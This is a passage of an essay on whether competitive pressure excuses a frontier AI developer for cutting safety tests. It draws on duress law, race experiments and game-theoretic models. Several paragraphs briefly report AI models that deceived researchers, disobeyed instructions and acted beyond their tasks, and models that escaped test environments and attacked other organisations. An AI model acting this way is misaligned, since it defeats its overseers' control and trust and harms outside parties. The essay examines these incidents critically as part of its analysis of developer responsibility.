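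Developer A fares worst when compared with an imagined well-run firm. British law judges organisations similarly. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty only if its conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of it in the circumstances, and jurors may consider whether its attitudes and accepted practices encouraged the failure. A well-run developer that had promised eight weeks of tests would have started them earlier, kept enough cash to cover a delay, or raised money from investors who accepted its testing rules. It would have lost sales to the rival's release, but it could have finished the tests. Developer A could not finish them, or thought it could not, because it had failed to prepare.

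This approach depends heavily on what "well-run" means. If it means profitable, the imagined firm might cut its tests even sooner than Developer A did. If it means typical of the market, the test becomes predictive again, and widespread corner-cutting would excuse every company that did it. The imagined firm has to be one that takes its own safety promises seriously, which is a moral standard and needs a moral defence. It also has to share the circumstances that Developer A could not help, since it would be unfair to expect a young company with one product to have Google's reserves.

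The well-run firm is the best of the three comparisons for judging the outsiders' complaint against the company, because the company as a whole made the promise and profited from the release. The other two are more useful for deciding how much to blame particular people. A chief executive who argued for a delay is less to blame than the directors who outvoted her, even though the company's own plea fails.

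One objection to all these comparisons is that a company feels no fear, while in Gardner's account people have the excuse of duress only so far as they acted in reasonable fear. And if duress is a concession to human frailty, a company has none to excuse. This is a good reason to be less generous to companies than to people, but it still makes sense to ask whether a company showed reasonable firmness. Its managers and directors feel fear, and the company can act on that fear, as its minutes and emails may show. People already call companies careless or dishonest because of how they decide and act, and can judge their steadfastness in the same way.

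### Whether a competitive market is a characteristic

Developer A might also argue that, since jurors imagine a person who shares the defendant's characteristics, outsiders should imagine a firm in the same competitive market. This fits part of *Bowen* well. Stuart-Smith allowed for categories of people who may be less able to resist pressure, and companies with close rivals have less room to resist than a monopolist, which could finish its tests and lose almost nothing.

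But the market is already part of the threat. Outsiders consider it when they ask what Developer A feared and whether its fear was reasonable. If they then imagined a firm that the market had made less able to resist, they would count the same pressure twice. Similarly, a man threatened by a gang cannot ask jurors to treat the threat as a characteristic that makes him less firm.

The characteristics that Stuart-Smith accepted also affect how well people can resist a threat, or how much they could lose by it, and most are not self-inflicted. Developer A, by contrast, chose its market. Stuart-Smith excluded weakness caused by drink or drugs, even though it can be real, and a company that weakened itself by promising investors an early release is in a similar position.

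If "being in a competitive market" means only that such companies tend to give in, the reasoning in *Horne* excludes it, because the test would then require imagining a firm company that competition easily sways. The allowance would also cover the whole industry, since every frontier developer has close rivals. Stuart-Smith's categories separate some people from an ordinary standard that still applies to everyone else, but this category would leave no frontier developer subject to that standard.

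Some facts about a developer could still count. If it is small or depends on a single product, the same delay threatens it more seriously, much as pregnancy gives a woman more to fear. A regulator's order or a cyberattack might have stopped its tests for a month through no fault of its own, leaving it less able to respond. These circumstances distinguish one developer from others, and outsiders can check them against records. Developer A has cited none of them and has mentioned only its rival.

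## How much firmness can be expected of a frontier AI developer

Outsiders who judge Developer A by the pressure it should have withstood still have to decide how much pressure that is. Expecting more than any company could manage would be unfair, so it helps to know how strongly competition pushes developers towards risk and how real developers have responded.

### How hard competition pushes

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied the pressure on individual people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them to play companies racing each other to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them more points immediately, whatever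 the rival did. If the two chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player got 0.6. If both chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. Each round from the fifth on had a one in five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

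The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90 per cent than with one of 60, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. In an unplanned analysis, the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's choice in the previous round. If the rival had chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would do so were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then choose Unsafe about 65 to 70 per cent of the time. In the kind of model the researchers had preregistered, the effect was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

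The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which the paper's title stresses, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

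People seem to copy a rival's risk-taking, at least in a short game. The experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition, because every player had a rival and Unsafe always paid more in the round. It also can't show that giving in is excusable. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody did anything that needed an excuse, whereas a company that cuts its tests puts other people at risk.

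*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the same pressure mathematically. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves its chance of arriving first but leaves less for safety, which raises the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. The more firms there are, the larger the share each spends on speed.

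The model also includes a critical number of firms, above which they keep racing even though they expect to lose on average. In an invented example, five equal firms compete for a prize worth $100 billion, with a 20 per cent chance that the race ends in a disaster that would cost every firm $150 billion, including any that had dropped out. Each firm's expected gain is a fifth of 80 per cent of $100 billion, or $16 billion, and its expected loss is 20 per cent of $150 billion, or $30 billion. All five would be better off without the race, but if one firm leaves and the risk stays the same, it gives up the $16 billion and still faces the expected loss of $30 billion. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

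This helps to explain how company leaders can warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the race, but it doesn't excuse them. Each firm in the model does what is best for itself given what the others do, and such a choice can still wrong the people it endangers.

The model also counts against the idea that one company can do nothing. If a firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may gain. This is awkward for a developer that has withdrawn such a commitment, though Anthropic could reply that its old promise was never convincing enough to have this effect. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that racing is inevitable. In its model of two firms, both are more likely to hold back when safety progresses faster, the risk of disaster is higher, or the firms are more patient. But a race can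 persist even if safety improves almost as fast as the technology.

### What developers have done under pressure

Developers have sometimes resisted competitive pressure. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, introduced in May 2025, include filters that check users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic later said that it had put them in place alone and at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", although it doubted that it could do the same for stricter tiers. It gave no figures, but a company that cites competition as an excuse has no obvious reason to understate what safety costs.

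Anthropic made a bigger sacrifice in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. But it had a comfortable lead at the time, so the episode is better evidence of what a leader can give up than of what Developer A could. The decision also came two months after Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment. Defenders can say that the company didn't need a binding promise to act carefully, and critics can say that it may not have such a lead next time. Anthropic also stood up to an explicit threat in February, when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

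In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The model "didn't quite meet the bar", in words quoted by CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It had reportedly disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and done things outside its assigned tasks (Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The safety report on the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated 17 November, so the cancellation set OpenAI back by between two and a half and seven weeks.

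OpenAI could comfortably wait. Earlier that month it had said that GPT-6 Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), and it had released two more models the week before the cancellation. It was also under heavy scrutiny because its models had recently attacked other organisations. Competition is one pressure among several. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that legal liability and the commercial value of reliable products can push companies towards safety.

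Those attacks followed a decision much like Developer A's. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no safeguards. The models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations. This account comes from *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in Business Standard.

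The report doesn't establish that better monitoring would have stopped the attacks. It describes pressure from a release date, not from a particular rival. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. That was before the commercial rush began, so competition can't fully explain the company's habits.

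In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its latest models for dangerous abilities, compared with months for earlier models. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to OpenAI's wish to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which may be partly true, since a shorter test isn't always worse. The same month, OpenAI added the competitor clause to its safety framework. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) found that ethical oversight at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft lost influence when deployment became urgent, but the study relied on public documents and reports and could not measure how often this happened.

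The record probably makes developers look firmer than they are, because companies announce the launches they cancel, while the public usually learns of ignored warnings through leaks. Still, OpenAI went ahead with poorly monitored tests and later cancelled a launch in the same year, facing the same rivals. The cancellation makes it hard to argue that competition had left it no choice about the tests.

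### Reasons for a high standard

Frontier developers chose work that can endanger strangers, and people rarely accept competition as an excuse from other companies that did so, even when the pressure was real. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of Ford, which planned to design and build a new car in only 25 months as competition from foreign carmakers grew in the 1960s. The car, the Pinto, became notorious for catching fire when hit from behind. Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus when it developed the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

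Developers also understand the danger better than the people they expose to it. OpenAI researchers helped write *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which explained how racing could reduce spending on safety until even the winner barely gained. Seven years later, Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company that gives investors this warning can't plausibly claim that it didn't know the risks when it hurried.

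The leading companies can also afford to wait. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September 2026, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". This valuation is not cash, and investors may pay so much only because they expect the company to stay ahead. But a company that can raise $30 billion can pay its staff for eight more weeks of testing.

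The main reason for a high standard is the harm that outsiders could suffer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts assessed 24 risks in late 2025, over three rounds in which they could read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. On average, they gave races between developers or states a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, so the figure is not the chance of a million deaths. It summarises expert opinion and does not measure how often catastrophes happen.

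The experts judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave most of the responsibility for dealing with those risks to general-purpose AI developers, governments and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility partly as the ability to reduce a risk, so the experts were not simply assigning blame. But the finding does describe the position of Developer A, which could have prevented harm that the people who suffered it could not prevent.

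### Reasons for a lower standard

A standard designed for OpenAI or Google could be unfair to a smaller company, since the same loss threatens it more seriously. Losing $500 million by waiting may barely affect a large developer but force a smaller one to dismiss half its staff.

The risk is also often unclear. Laboratory studies like those Anthropic relied on to assess biological dangers take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company would soon close if it gave up a fifth of its revenue for every danger that nobody could rule out. This is a good argument against waiting for complete certainty, but it doesn't help Developer A much, because Developer A didn't know how dangerous its model was partly because it had skipped its own tests.

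Managers also have duties to staff and investors, and it would be strange to praise a company for ignoring those duties. But investors accept the risk of losing money in return for a share of the profits, and staff can at least bargain over their pay. The strangers in Developer A's case did not agree to bear any risk and received nothing in return.

Developers also say that their safety work depends on their staying in business. The Chicago model gives this some support. When there are few competitors, more money for each firm can make the race safer, because the firm can spend more on both speed and safety. If Developer A lost a fifth of its revenue, it might spend less on safety. But above the critical number of firms, extra money makes a disaster more likely. It is unclear whether today's industry is above or below that number.

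The reasons for a high standard seem stronger the more of the danger outsiders bear. The reasons for a lower one mostly concern how much a company should give up for a doubtful gain in safety, so they matter a good deal for precautions that require a large sacrifice and hardly at all for those that require little.

### Five expectations, from disclosure to stopping

**Disclosing the risk** is the least that outsiders can expect, and it takes almost no time. On the day of the release, Developer A could have published which tests it had cut short and what they were for, so that customers and regulators could take precautions. A detailed list of untested dangers might help somebody exploit them, so the company could give the details to a government agency and a summary to the public. A frank company might also lose customers to a secretive one, but that is a small sacrifice, and Anthropic's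 warnings about the end of humanity did not put off its investors. Their reaction also shows that general warnings achieve little, so disclosure has to be about the particular release. Even then, it won't protect people who never read it.

**Keeping existing safeguards** is somewhat harder. Filters and protection against theft use computing power, and filters sometimes block harmless questions. But a company has already built and budgeted for them, and Anthropic's experience suggests that it can keep them even if its rivals don't. The best argument for dropping a filter is that it protects nobody if a rival offers an equally capable model without one, since anybody who wants help with a weapon will use the rival's. A company that can prove this in a particular case has a reasonable defence, but usually it can't, because it knows too little about the rival's model. Outsiders can expect it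 to keep each safeguard until it has that proof or an equally good replacement.

**Pressing for binding rules** is a smaller sacrifice for a developer than it might seem. In the University of Chicago article, Bueno de Mesquita notes that firms may support common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company that really feels forced to cut corners should want such rules, and if it stays silent or lobbies against them, outsiders have reason to doubt its plea of duress. In autumn 2026 developers had a chance to press for them, because the White House was considering whether to turn its voluntary accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. However, rules that the biggest companies help to write may keep smaller competitors out, and no law could have passed in the two weeks before the rival's release. This expectation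 therefore concerns what a developer has done over the years, though a good record doesn't make a dangerous release any safer.

**Delaying by weeks** is the first expectation that can cost a lot of revenue. A delay gives a developer time to run tests that may find serious problems. Without such tests, OpenAI might have sold the public a model that tried to deceive its own researchers. However, the companies known to have waited were ahead or had other new models to sell. Developer A had neither advantage, and by waiting it might have lost some customers permanently. The tests might also have found nothing. But Developer A had published a rule that called for these tests, the delay had a fixed end, and the company expected to keep four-fifths of its revenue. Outsiders could fairly expect it to wait, or at least to finish the tests for the most dangerous abilities.

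**Stopping** means giving up frontier development, at least until the dangers are under control. The best argument for it comes from the Chicago model. With fewer firms, each spends a smaller share on speed, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find this effect even if the industry's total resources stay the same. So one company's departure might reduce the danger even if its rivals hired all its staff and bought all its computers. But the result depends on the number of firms, and it doesn't settle what happens if the most careful firm leaves. The remaining firms would also have more power, and the departing company's staff and investors would lose far more than in a short delay. It would be too much to expect a company to give up its main business over a risk that nobody can estimate. But it is fair to expect this if the company has concluded that it can't control the models it is building,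 or if it can keep up only by skipping the tests that would show whether it can.

### A leader, a laggard and a company running out of money

Developer A's case lies between these extremes, since it was two weeks behind its rival and far from closing. What outsiders could fairly expect of it depends on its position. The table shows three variations, each with a rule that calls for eight more weeks of testing.

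| Expectation | Market leader | Six months behind | Five weeks from insolvency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, and warn the government early |
| Keep existing safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Press for binding rules | Yes, and take the lead | Yes, with other companies | Support them publicly |
| Delay by weeks | All eight weeks | As long as the model's abilities require | Four weeks, for the most dangerous abilities |
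| Stop | If it can't control its models | If it can keep up only by skipping tests | If it can't finish even the smaller set of tests |

Suppose first that Developer A already sells the best model on the market, and that the rival's release will only match it. Waiting might cost A 5 per cent of its revenue. That pressure is slight, so A can hardly plead duress. A's choice also matters more because rivals are more likely to follow a leader that cuts its tests than an obscure company that does. In the race experiment, players tended to answer an Unsafe move with another. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated players using fixed strategies. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, the most successful strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. When it was 10 per cent, choosing Unsafe every time did better. A leader that believes its own warnings is in something like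 the 90 per cent case, so it has a selfish reason to be careful first.

If Developer A is six months behind, it is under much greater pressure, and its managers deserve more sympathy. But its argument that the world needs it at the frontier is weaker, since others already offer better models. It may need fewer tests if its model can do nothing dangerous that well-protected models can't already do, but the same would be true of a rich company with the same model, because weak finances don't make a model less dangerous. A laggard that could catch up only by skipping tests on a highly capable model should sell smaller models instead, because the public would lose little if it left the frontier.

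The hardest case is a company that is running out of money. Suppose it spends $20 million a week and has $100 million left, enough for five weeks. The full tests would take eight weeks and leave it $60 million short. The smaller set would take four, leaving a week to spare. During those four weeks, the company can look for a lender or a buyer and earn some money by giving a few trusted customers early access. If the smaller set finds nothing alarming, and the company says publicly which tests are missing when it releases the model, it should be excused from most of the blame, because it has done nearly everything it could without going out of business.

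A company with only one week's money can't finish even those tests. Managers who released the model anyway would deserve more sympathy than managers who did the same to protect a funding round, especially if a sudden event such as a lender's collapse had left the company short of money. Their staff would have a lot to lose. But an unchecked frontier model is just as dangerous to strangers when its maker is poor, and the company could sell itself or close instead of releasing it. Outsiders could reasonably blame the managers less and still insist that the company should not have released the model.
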